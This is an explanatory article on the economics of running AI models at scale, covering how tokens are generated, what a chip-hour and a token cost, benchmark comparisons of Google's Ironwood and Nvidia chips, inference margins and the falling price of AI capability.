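# Token factories: how cloud companies run mixed fleets of AI chips, what a token costs, and who controls the supply

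## What a token factory is

A token factory is a data centre, or a fleet of them, that a company runs as a plant for turning electricity and capital into tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes and that providers bill for. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, and Microsoft, which buys them in very large numbers, both use the term. The term implies that a better factory produces more tokens per dollar and per watt.

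### Tokens, training and inference

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word or part of one. Software first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed list and replaces each one with a number. In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so a 1,500-word report is about 2,000 tokens long.

The model consists of billions of numbers called weights. In training, the developer sets these weights by running enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusting them until it predicts the next token well. Inference means using the trained model to answer requests. Training is a large job with an end, while inference continues for as long as people use the model.

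Each request also takes more inference than it used to. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) read files, run programs and try again when something fails, all of which consumes tokens. In the keynote recorded in Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang estimated that over two years the computation behind the work had grown about 10,000-fold and usage perhaps 100-fold, which makes a million-fold rise in demand. Huang called this a feeling that the whole industry shares, so the figure is best read as an impression, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in it because it sells the chips.

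### How a model answers one request

The chips that do this work are accelerators, designed for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google has the TPU, Amazon has Trainium and Microsoft has Maia. The properties that matter most for inference are how many operations an accelerator performs per second and its memory bandwidth, which is how fast it can move data from memory to its computing circuits.

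Suppose a user pastes in a report of 2,000 tokens and asks for a summary. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. For every token, each layer computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that the model uses to take that token into account when it processes later ones. The chip stores these lists in memory as the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

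In the next stage, decode, the model passes the token it has just written through all its layers, together with the contents of the cache, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, and the chip adds that token's keys and values to the cache as the cycle repeats. Without the cache, the chip would have to recompute the keys and values of the entire conversation for each new token. Even with the cache, decode goes one token at a time, because the model cannot write the tenth token of an answer before the ninth.

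An example with invented round numbers shows why the two phases strain different parts of the chip. A model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. It runs on a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and reads 3.5 trillion bytes per second from memory. Each token needs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of about 140 billion operations.

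| Phase | Time to read the weights | Time for the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 2,000 tokens together | 20 milliseconds | 280 milliseconds |
| Decode, one token for one user | 20 milliseconds | 0.14 milliseconds |

In prefill, the chip reads the weights once and uses them for all 2,000 tokens, so its speed is limited by arithmetic. In decode, it reads the same 70 gigabytes of weights to produce a single token, and its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. Memory bandwidth limits this user to 50 tokens per second. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would nearly halve prefill time but barely speed up decode.

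Operators recover much of that waste by serving many users together, because reading the weights once can then produce a token for each user. But each conversation needs its own KV cache, which limits the savings. If the model stores 160 kilobytes per token, a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a 16-gigabyte cache, which the chip must also read for each new token in that conversation. Huang expects inputs to grow from around 100,000 tokens towards millions. At a million tokens, the cache in this example would be more than twice the size of the model.

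Chip designers face the same conflict. A chip needs a lot of arithmetic capacity for high total output and a lot of bandwidth for quick answers, but it has limited area to divide between them. In the Nvidia keynote, Huang called the two aims "enemies of each other" and announced a system that moves the part of decode that needs high bandwidth onto a separate kind of chip.

### Who buys from whom

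The largest owners of data centres, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. They buy accelerators from Nvidia and its rival AMD, and several also design their own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the top five hyperscalers bring in 60% of the company's business. The rest comes from regional and national clouds, ordinary companies, research computers and other sources. Neoclouds are newer firms whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, an early neocloud, started solely to host GPUs, according to Huang.

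AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from companies like these. Microsoft (2025) told investors on its 29 October earnings call that OpenAI had just contracted to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft also owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a share of OpenAI's revenue, offers both companies' models to its cloud customers, uses them in its Copilot assistants, and trains its own models that can replace them. Nvidia was both Oracle's supplier and its first AI customer, according to Huang. He used the term "token factories" for firms such as Fireworks and Together, which run models for other businesses and sell the output.

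A few frontier model developers therefore account for a large share of cloud companies' signed contracts. On its 28 January call, Microsoft (2026) put its backlog of signed commercial contracts at $625 billion, with about 45% of it, or some $280 billion, from OpenAI. These developers account for a much smaller share of current revenue. Microsoft (2026) said on its July call that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue for the year had come from customers other than frontier model developers.

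### Where the term came from

The comparison of data centres to factories dates back to at least March 2022. *Keynote Wrap-Up*, Caulfield's report for Nvidia on Huang's speech that month, quotes Huang calling data centres "giant AI factories", where raw data goes in and "intelligence goes out". These factories were mainly for training and refining models, and intelligence has no unit of measurement. By mid-2025, Nvidia was using the token as a unit of output. Its *AI Factories Are Redefining Data Centers* measures a factory's product by token throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, and ranks high-volume inference as the factory's most critical job.

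Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was talking about "tokens per watt per dollar" by April 2025. Storyboard18's *Microsoft CEO reveals what he would do if he ever quit* reports his explanation that tokens stand for the work a model does, dollars for the cost of running it, and watts for the energy it uses. On the October 2025 call, Nadella added the idea of a factory. His prepared text included the phrase "a planet-scale cloud and AI factory". When an analyst later asked whether the industry was in a bubble, he replied that one of two things that matter is "how efficient is our planet scale token factory". In this account, efficiency begins with what Microsoft calls a fungible fleet, whose capacity can move between customers, between models, and between training and inference.

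In January 2026, Nadella divided Microsoft's technology into three layers and called the lowest "Cloud & Token Factory". He named tokens per watt per dollar as the key metric for that layer. Microsoft expects to improve it by keeping the chips busier and by lowering the total cost of owning and running them.

Read literally, the metric misbehaves. Suppose a company builds an exact copy of a data centre next door. Tokens, watts and dollars all double, so tokens divided by watts and then by dollars falls by half, although nothing has become less efficient. The phrase makes sense only as shorthand for two ratios that an operator watches together, tokens per dollar and tokens per watt. (Nadella sometimes puts the dollar first, which changes nothing.)

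Operators have good reasons to watch both cost and power. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said on the October 2025 call that for some years the company had been short of space and power for its chips more than the chips themselves. A site with a one-gigawatt connection will never draw two, as Huang put it in March 2026, and it costs about $40 billion before anyone installs a computer. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* recommends that operators track revenue per megawatt. That ratio leaves out the cost of the chips, which benefits Nvidia as the seller. Microsoft, as a buyer, still includes cost in its measure.

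### How far the comparison with a factory goes

Much of the comparison to a factory holds. A token factory is an expensive plant with a fixed maximum output, its machines wear out or become outdated, and its owner can sell several grades of product. The ways the comparison fails affect how one should read the numbers.

A token factory cannot stockpile its output, because it cannot generate an answer before someone asks the question. If demand is 100 units for twelve hours of the day and 20 for the other twelve, a manufacturer that can store its goods could meet it with a capacity of 60. A token factory that has to answer at once needs a capacity of 100, and on average 40% of it is idle. The closest thing to inventory is a saved KV cache, which lets the chip skip some prefill, but only for requests that begin with the same text.

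An operator can move some work to quiet hours. Training runs and the production of synthetic training data can wait, which is a large part of the case for a fungible fleet. For now, idle capacity is barely a problem at Microsoft, which reported on every quarterly call from October 2025 to July 2026 that demand exceeded capacity. Hood said in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of chips, the largest part of its spending. That would help it avoid buying chips it didn't need, but it wouldn't help with the ones already running. On the same call, Nadella recommended a book about 1873, a year of financial panic after a railway boom, and added that "you've got to run an efficient railroad". A railway is arguably a better comparison than a factory, because unused chip time, like an empty seat on a train that has left, can't be sold later.

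Tokens are not all the same product. Nadella has called them "a new commodity", as Arab News reported in *Economies must turn AI tokens into growth, says Microsoft CEO*, and Huang uses the word too, but the prices in Huang's keynote range from a free tier through $3, $6 and $45 to a hypothetical $150 per million tokens, depending on the size of the model, the length of the input and the speed of the reply. Models also split text differently, so the same page can be 500 tokens in one model and 600 in another. A company that moves its users from a large model to a small one will report more tokens per dollar from the same plant, whether or not the answers are as good.

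Tokens from a small model are sometimes as good as those from a frontier model, which partly supports the view that tokens are a commodity. Microsoft said in July 2026 that a small coding model of its own matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at significantly lower cost. In one of Microsoft's security systems, a small model handles 90% of the tasks and a frontier model handles the rest. Tokens from different models are therefore interchangeable for only some work, and a total token count doesn't show how much of the work that is.

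The most serious weakness of the comparison is that more tokens don't always mean more useful work. Suppose two models do the same job. The first charges $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. The second charges $4 per million, uses 60,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. An attempt costs 20 cents with the first model and 24 cents with the second. If failures are easy to spot and the user simply tries again, a finished job costs on average 25 cents with the first model and 40 cents with the second, even though the first charges two and a half times as much per token.

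At Davos in January 2026, Windows Central reported, Microsoft CEO Nadella warned that the industry would lose "even the social permission" to use scarce energy for tokens that do not improve things like health, education and business. Two months later, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft CEO Nadella* (2026), he asked why Microsoft used so many tokens, at times on "the most token inefficient things", and proposed that models hand more of their work to ordinary software. On its April call, Microsoft (2026) said it wanted customers to "eval-max their outcomes", meaning to raise their scores on tests of results. By July, Microsoft was talking about a "cost-to-outcome curve". In October, Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Nadella said that "token-maxxing", or increasing consumption for its own sake, serves nobody's purpose.

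This answer is right in principle, but the evidence for it is thin. Microsoft's July figures include a coding model whose suggestions developers accept more often, with median token use down 10%. Acceptance is a better measure than token counts, but it doesn't show that the finished software works. Microsoft's security system matched Anthropic's much larger Mythos model at half the cost, but this was on a benchmark, where success is defined in advance. Most office work has no such definition. Microsoft's incentives are also mixed, because it moved GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, to usage-based billing in June 2026 and now earns more when customers consume more. On the same July call, Nadella reported as good news that the number of customers using Microsoft's AI platform at a rate of a trillion tokens a year had quadrupled from a year earlier.

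## Working out what a token costs

The cost of a token depends on what a chip costs per hour and how many tokens it processes in that hour:

cost per million tokens = cost of a chip-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

A chip-hour is one accelerator available for one hour. Tokens per second is the chip's throughput at full load, and utilisation here means the share of that throughput the chip actually delivers. A chip that costs $2 an hour and can process 5,000 tokens a second can process 18 million tokens in the hour's 3,600 seconds. A million tokens therefore cost 11 cents at full load, and 22 cents if customers send only half that much work. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, a comparison of Nvidia and AMD chips, uses the same formula without utilisation, which assumes the chip is always fully loaded.

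The cost of a token is easy to calculate, but the inputs are uncertain. The cost of a chip-hour depends on a guess about how long the chip will stay useful, and throughput depends on how quickly the operator chooses to answer each user.

### What goes into a chip-hour

The cost of a chip-hour is the chip's total cost of ownership, meaning everything it costs to own and run the chip over its life, divided by the hours in that life. *Total cost of ownership*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on AI hardware, lists the servers around the chip, the network, power delivery, cooling, buildings, finance and maintenance among these costs.

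Stock analysts at Bernstein estimated the cost of a large Nvidia data center in June 2026, and 卜 reported their figures on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs costs about $9.1 million, including $1.27 million for the network. A one-gigawatt site holds about 3,557 racks, or 256,000 GPUs. The land, building, and power and cooling equipment cost another $15 billion. Electricity costs $1.3 billion a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which Bernstein considers a high price.

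Converting these figures into an hourly cost also requires assumptions about lifetime and interest rate. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) puts the useful life of a GPU cluster at four to five years and the typical lease on a large data centre at 15 years or more. *How much do tokens really cost?* (Wickham, 2026) assumes 8% interest for a borrower buying a single server. The table below uses five years for the equipment, 15 for the building and 8% for the cost of capital, the return that lenders and investors require.

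| Part of the cost | Starting figure | Per chip-hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | $7.83 million a rack, over 5 years | $2.48 | 50% |
| Network | $1.27 million a rack, over 5 years | $0.40 | 8% |
| Building, power and cooling equipment | $15 billion a gigawatt, over 15 years | $0.45 | 9% |
| Cost of capital | 8% a year on the three items above | $1.06 | 21% |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt | $0.58 | 12% |
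| Staff | 10 people at an assumed $200,000 a year | under $0.01 | under 1% |
| Total | | $4.98 | 100% |

In the first row, for example, $7.83 million divided by 72 GPUs is $108,750 per GPU. Dividing that by the 43,800 hours in five years gives $2.48 an hour. The cost of capital is the interest on a loan that the owner repays in equal instalments, like a mortgage.

The computing equipment, including its share of the interest, accounts for about 73% of the total. That is slightly more than the 60–70% of yearly cost in a detailed model by Jovan Stojkovic of UT Austin and three Microsoft engineers, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (2026). The staff figure comes from Bernstein's estimate that even the largest data centres need only eight to ten people. That looks too low for a site with a quarter of a million GPUs, but 500 people at the same salary would add only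 about 4 cents an hour.

The assumed equipment lifetime and interest rate matter much more. If the equipment lasts four years instead of five, the cost of a chip-hour rises from $4.98 to $5.72. Raising the interest rate to 13%, which SemiAnalysis once used for a relatively poor operator of Nvidia's older H100 chips, has the same effect. Doubling the price of electricity would add 58 cents. Even if an idle chip used no power, it would cost its owner 88% as much as a busy one, which is why the formula divides the whole cost by utilisation.

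### A worked example: Google's Ironwood

Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, is a good example because SemiAnalysis has published both an estimate of its hourly cost and a measurement of its throughput. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reported the first independent inference results for the chip in September 2026. The tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) with 397 billion weights, and had 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. When each user received 20 tokens a second, each chip processed 9,364 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers. SemiAnalysis estimates that an Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour.

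At that rate, a chip processes 33.7 million tokens an hour. Dividing its hourly cost of $1.03 by 33.7 gives about 3 cents per million tokens at full load. The cost rises to about 5 cents at 60% utilisation and about 10 cents at 30%.

This throughput is closer to the best case than to what is typical. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software, with this model as their first target, and the benchmark supplied a steady stream of requests. Users would also have waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, which is fine for a long report but slow for a chat.

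SemiAnalysis calls the $1.03 Google's internal cost. An outside buyer also pays the seller's margin. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates the two costs because a chip's value for money depends on which one you use. Ibarra and colleagues found that Ironwood produced 76.7% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200 at Google's cost, but 50.4% more at an outside buyer's cost. The chips and their throughput are the same in both comparisons, so the outside buyer's cost must be about 17% higher, or roughly $1.21 an hour.

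A sale to Anthropic provides a rough check. Patel and colleagues valued 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks at about $10 billion, or $25,000 each. Spread over five years at 8% interest, that is 71 cents an hour per chip, which leaves 50 cents of the $1.21 for the building, electricity and everything else. The equipment then accounts for 59% of the hourly cost, close to the 60–70% in the Microsoft model. The figures are at least consistent with one another, although the price and the hourly cost both come from SemiAnalysis.

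### Why faster answers cost more

A chip's throughput, the total number of tokens it produces per second, depends heavily on whether the operator has it serve many users slowly or a few quickly.

In the earlier example, the chip takes 20 milliseconds to read the model's weights. During decode, each read produces one token for every user. If each conversation is 8,000 tokens long and each token takes up 160 kilobytes in the KV cache, reading the caches adds 0.37 milliseconds per user. If the chip costs $1 an hour and only does decode, the results are as follows.

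| Users at once | Time per step | Speed for each user | Total output | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 ms | 49 tokens/s | 49 tokens/s | $5.66 |
| 8 | 22.9 ms | 44 tokens/s | 349 tokens/s | $0.80 |
| 32 | 31.7 ms | 32 tokens/s | 1,009 tokens/s | $0.28 |
| 64 | 43.4 ms | 23 tokens/s | 1,475 tokens/s | $0.19 |

Going from one user to eight slows each user by about a tenth and cuts the cost per token by 86%. Adding more users helps less later on, because reading the caches begins to take longer than reading the weights. Going from 32 users to 64 slows everyone by more than a quarter and cuts the cost per token by about a third.

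This chip can generate at most 50 tokens a second for any one user. To go faster, the operator has to split the model across several chips, which read different parts of the weights at the same time. The operator then pays for all of those chips, and the chips lose some time exchanging results.

Ironwood's tokens also cost more when responses are faster. Based on an outside buyer's costs, a million tokens cost 3.6 cents when each user receives 20 tokens a second. They cost 9.8 cents at settings where half of all requests finish within 20 seconds. At 100 tokens a second per user, they cost 18.1 cents, about five times as much as at 20.

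A chip-hour costs $1.21 at every one of these settings, so throughput at the fastest must have fallen to about 1,860 tokens a second, of which about a ninth are output tokens. This implies that each chip was writing roughly 50 answers at once at the slow setting and only two at the fast one. A user waits 50 seconds for the chip to write a 1,000-token answer at the slow setting and 10 seconds at the fast one.

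Some customers will pay more for speed. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (*AI Value Capture*, 2026) note that Anthropic charged six times the regular price for a fast version of its Opus model, and they believe its margin on the fast version was higher. If so, the price rose by more than the cost of serving the model.

### Input tokens and output tokens

All Ironwood figures are per million total tokens, and eight of every nine of those tokens are the user's prompt. A single request in the test has 9,000 tokens and costs about 0.16 cents at the fast setting. There are several reasonable ways to divide this cost among the tokens.

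| How to divide the cost | Input, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Equally over all tokens | $0.18 | $0.18 |
| Output at five times the input rate | $0.13 | $0.63 |
| Everything to output | none | $1.63 |

Model developers often use something like the second method in their price lists. Opus, for example, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Charging more for output makes some physical sense, because decode takes more chip time per token than prefill. The third method suits a buyer who thinks of the answer as the product. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, from Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, estimates that running open models on rented chips costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens at full utilisation. With all the cost charged to output, Ironwood's slow setting comes to $0.32, which is within that range,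 although the hardware and models differ.

The effects of these choices multiply. Google's own cost is 3 cents per million tokens at full load and the slow setting, when spread over all tokens. An outside buyer's cost is about $2.70 per million at 60% utilisation and the fast setting, when charged entirely to output. The second figure is nearly 90 times the first, for the same chip running the same model. A cost per million tokens therefore means very little without the speed, the utilisation and the mix of input and output behind it.

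The mix in the September test is also becoming less typical. Each request was a fresh prompt with a single answer, whereas an agent resends a growing conversation at every step, most of which the operator can serve from the saved KV cache. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) followed up in November with tests of agent work because customers were asking for them.

### Four figures that people confuse

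The cost of owning a chip, the price of renting one, the price of a token and the cost of a finished task are four different figures. People arguing about whether AI is expensive often switch between them without saying so.

An Ironwood costs Google, its owner, the $1.03 an hour given above. Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic would pay Google about $1.60 an hour to rent one. At the slow setting and full load, a million tokens would therefore cost Google 3.1 cents and Anthropic 4.7 cents. Rent is lower on longer contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) puts the yearly rent for a megawatt of AI computing at about $40 million on contracts of three to six months and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts.

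Few customers pay a developer's or host's list price on every token, because providers give a large discount on input they can read from a saved cache. Cached input for Opus cost 50 cents per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate. Nishball and colleagues found that their coding agents read about 300 tokens for each one they wrote, with over 90% of the input coming from the cache. Suppose an agent reads 270 cached tokens and 30 new ones and writes one. At list prices, these 301 tokens cost an average of $1.03 per million, close to the firm's estimate of $0.99. A customer who considered only the $25 list price for output would overestimate the bill by a factor of about 25.

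A model with a higher price per token can still cost less per finished task, as in the earlier example of two models doing the same job. Ornn compared 11 open-weight models with 8 closed ones and found that the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a closed model of similar ability. These costs exclude the time of the person who checks the work.

### Whether companies sell tokens below cost

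Many customers suspect that AI companies use investors' money to sell tokens at a loss, and will raise prices once people depend on their products. Wickham, who works with the software company Posit, tested this idea with Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Wickham considers the model nearly as good as the leading closed models. Any host can sell access to an open-weight model, so competition should push its price down towards the cost of running it.

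Wickham found 21 sellers, whose prices for a typical coding agent ranged from $0.59 to $1.81 per million tokens, assuming 20 input tokens for each output token and 95% of the input cached. Six of them, including Moonshot and Amazon, charged exactly $1.13. Wickham takes this match as a sign that the price is sustainable, but the other hosts may just be copying Moonshot's price list. The sellers that charge less are arguably better evidence that $1.13 is sustainable, unless they are the ones using investors' money to subsidize their prices.

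Wickham then estimated the cost of running the model on one's own server. A server with eight Nvidia chips costs $550,000, or about $17,000 a month over three years at 8% interest. Space in a data centre adds $3,750 a month, bandwidth $600 and power about $700. With smaller items, the total is around $23,000 a month. At 6,000 tokens a second per chip, the server could process 124 billion tokens a month. At 75% utilisation, a million tokens would cost 25 cents, less than a quarter of the common price of $1.13.

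That leaves a lot of room for error in the estimate of utilisation. A host charging $1.13 would cover these costs at 16% utilisation, and the cheapest host, at $0.59, would need 31%. Speed is a bigger problem, because Wickham doesn't say how fast each user would be served at 6,000 tokens a second per chip. If faster service reduced throughput as much as it does on Ironwood, to about a fifth, the cost would be $1.23, which is more than most hosts charge. The calculation also leaves out staff, and Wickham relied on Anthropic's Claude for some of the costs, including data-centre space. The estimate is good evidence that hosts can make money on Kimi K3 at moderate speeds, but weaker evidence about fast service.

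For closed models, outsiders have to rely on estimates of the developer's margin, the share of revenue left after certain costs. Nishball and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic's margin on inference had risen from 38% to over 70% within months. At $0.99 per million tokens, a 70% margin implies a cost of about 30 cents. In October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, Palazzolo gave a figure of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. The two figures may not be comparable, since they may include different costs, but both are inconsistent with the idea that Anthropic loses money on each token it sells at list price.

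Wickham cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a $200 monthly subscription can provide $2,000 to $10,000 worth of tokens at list prices. With a 70% margin, those tokens would cost the developer $600 to $3,000, so it loses money on anyone who uses the whole allowance. It would break even on a subscriber who used a third of a $2,000 allowance. Wickham concludes that the subsidies are in these plans, which large companies can't buy. I think that is the most plausible reading of the evidence.

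The lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. For example, a score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

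The cost of a given level of AI ability is falling, but the exact rate is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* uses the measured cost of completing tasks and finds that a given level of ability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier.

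In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr objected that some of the fall may come from investors covering the companies' losses, and he expected prices to fall much more slowly without that support. Subsidies could explain some of the fall, but not most of it. If a company started out selling tokens at cost, then cut its price 13-fold a year while its costs stayed the same, after two years it would recover only 0.6% of its costs. If it went from charging twice its cost to charging half, its price would fall fourfold, which is about six and a half months of the trend.

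There is also direct evidence that costs fell. Nishball and colleagues report that a well-tuned system of Nvidia's GB300 chips processes about 17 times as many tokens per chip as a well-tuned H100 system, but each chip costs only about 70% more to own and run. By the formula, that cuts the cost of a token to about a tenth. The remaining fall in the price of a given score must come from models that need less computation to reach it, or from lower margins. Roodman and Bye suggest that margins matter early on, when the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge extra for it. The price of a new level falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

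This doesn't mean that the average customer's tokens get 13 times cheaper each year. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI didn't measure average prices. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two thirds in November 2025, to $5 and $25, but later announced its more capable Mythos model at $25 and $125, so a customer who always buys the best model may see no fall in price.

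Both tests also cover only the cost of running a model. Wickham estimates that training a model like Kimi K3 costs perhaps several hundred million dollars, which Moonshot's investors have paid. If training cost $300 million, and Moonshot earned the full 88 cents per million tokens between Wickham's estimated cost and the $1.13 price, it would have to sell about 340 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. About 300 of Wickham's servers would take a year to produce that many. Every token that customers buy from another host makes recovering the cost harder, unless the host pays Moonshot a share.

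A closed developer's finances depend on whether its margin on inference covers training, research and the next round of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, most of which it will have to pay for from revenue it hasn't earned yet.

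## Choosing which chips to buy

An operator can calculate the cost of a token on each chip and buy the chip with the lowest cost. But the result depends on how the test is set up as well as on the chip, and the cheapest chip for slow answers may not be the cheapest for fast ones. The largest operators run several makes of chip side by side, which can save money but also creates extra work and sometimes causes faults.

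### How to compare two chips

A fair comparison of tokens per dollar uses the same model, numerical precision, latency target and serving method on both chips. Otherwise, the result reflects differences in setup as well as the hardware and its price.

Numerical precision is the number of bits that store each weight. If the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example used 4 bits per weight instead of 8, the chip could read the weights in half the time, and a single user could receive 100 tokens a second instead of 50. A chipmaker that tested its own chip at 4 bits and a rival's at 8 could make its own look twice as fast even if the two chips were identical. Rounding the weights to 4 bits also makes the model somewhat less accurate, so the test would be comparing tokens of slightly different quality.

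The latency target is the longest wait the operator accepts, both for the first token and between tokens. Tokens generated on Ironwood cost about five times as much at 100 tokens a second per user as at 20, so the choice of target can affect cost more than the choice of hardware.

The serving method is how the software spreads work over the chips. The same chips can handle both prefill and decode, or each phase can have its own group of chips. The software may also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Separating the phases and using speculative decoding can both raise output without changing the hardware.

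A chip's specifications can't replace such a test. Trainium3 has eight cores that each perform 315 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *Hardware Accelerators for Generative AI*, a guide that uses Amazon's chips as its case study. The total, about 2.5 quadrillion, is a little over half the 4.6 quadrillion given for Ironwood in The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* (2026). Epoch AI also compares chips by peak 8-bit speed, converting them into H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100, but it warns that the conversion is approximate and works best for training, which depends mostly on arithmetic. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth, so a Trainium3 could produce much more or much less than half of Ironwood's output.

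### Ironwood against Nvidia's chips

The most useful public comparison comes from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on hundreds of chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) described it in February, when it covered Nvidia and AMD. In September, Ibarra and colleagues added Ironwood and compared it with Nvidia's B200 and B300. All three chips ran the Qwen3.5 test described earlier, at 8 bits. The same chips handled both prefill and decode, and the software did not use speculative decoding.

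| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 20 tokens/s per user | 3.6 cents | 5.4 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Cost per million tokens at a 20-second median response | 9.8 cents | 10.6 cents | 13.2 cents |
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens/s per user | 18.1 cents | 22.2 cents | 27.6 cents |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens/s per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
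| Average wait for the first token at 20 tokens/s per user | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |

These are an outside buyer's costs, spread over all tokens. The 5.4 cents for the B200 and 7.0 cents for the B300 follow from the finding that Ironwood produced about 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300.

Ironwood's lead comes mostly from its lower hourly cost. The results imply that Ironwood costs about $1.21 an hour to own and run, compared with $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. At 100 tokens a second per user, the B200 must have processed about 17% more tokens than Ironwood and the B300 about 22% more, but they cost 43% and 87% more. An operator with plenty of money but limited electricity might still prefer a chip with higher output, depending on how much power each chip draws.

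Ironwood's cost lead is also less secure than it looks in the first row. At that setting, Ironwood users waited more than twice as long for the first token as B300 users. An operator that promised a first token within four seconds would have to put fewer users on each Ironwood, which would raise the cost per token. At a 20-second median response, Ironwood was only 8% cheaper than the B200, and SemiAnalysis' estimates of the chips' hourly costs could easily be wrong by that much. At around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

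Two changes to the test favour Nvidia. One is using 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's newer chips perform directly and Ironwood does not. Ibarra and colleagues accept that Nvidia leads at 4 bits, but consider 8 bits the fair comparison because 4-bit answers are worse. The other is running prefill and decode on separate chips. In a further test, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 closely connected GPUs, did this while Ironwood still ran both phases on the same chips. The two were about equal for the quickest and slowest responses, but in between the GB300 produced about 30% more tokens per dollar. If that figure uses Google's internal cost for Ironwood, the gap for an outside buyer would be about 50%.

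Google has long separated the two phases for its own Gemini models, but in September 2026 it had not finished the software for customers to do the same. Ibarra and colleagues expect Ironwood to catch up within months. A chip designer would want both chips tested under identical conditions, but buyers need to know what each chip can do with the software available when they buy. On that basis, the GB300 was the better choice in September 2026 for an operator that wanted medium-speed responses and could run separate groups of chips.

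Any such ranking also dates quickly. By July, SemiAnalysis had tested engineering samples of Nvidia's next rack. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that the new rack processed five times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 rack, and 5.4 times as many per megawatt, with both running DeepSeek R1.

### What the large operators run

The four largest owners of AI computing all use their own accelerators alongside chips from other companies.

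| Operator | Own accelerators | Other makers' accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs, including Ironwood | Nvidia |
| Amazon | Trainium and the older Inferentia | Nvidia |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Nvidia and AMD |
| Meta | MTIA | Nvidia, AMD and Google |

Google relies most heavily on its own chips, which make it the largest owner of AI computing by Epoch AI's estimate. Its Ironwood chip handles both training and inference for Gemini, according to Google engineers Gupta and Krishnan (2025). The next generation, which The Next Web expects in late 2027, uses the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference.

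Amazon's newest chip is Trainium3. According to Constellation Research's *AWS launches AI factory service, Trainium 3 with Trainium 4 on deck*, Amazon said at launch that the new system had 4.4 times the computing power of its Trainium2 predecessor, 3.9 times the memory bandwidth and 3.5 times the tokens per megawatt. Part of the gain comes from using more chips. The largest Trainium3 server holds 144, up from 64 in its predecessor, so each chip has only about twice the computing power of the old one. These figures compare Amazon's new system with its older one, so a customer can't use them to decide whether to buy it instead of Nvidia's.

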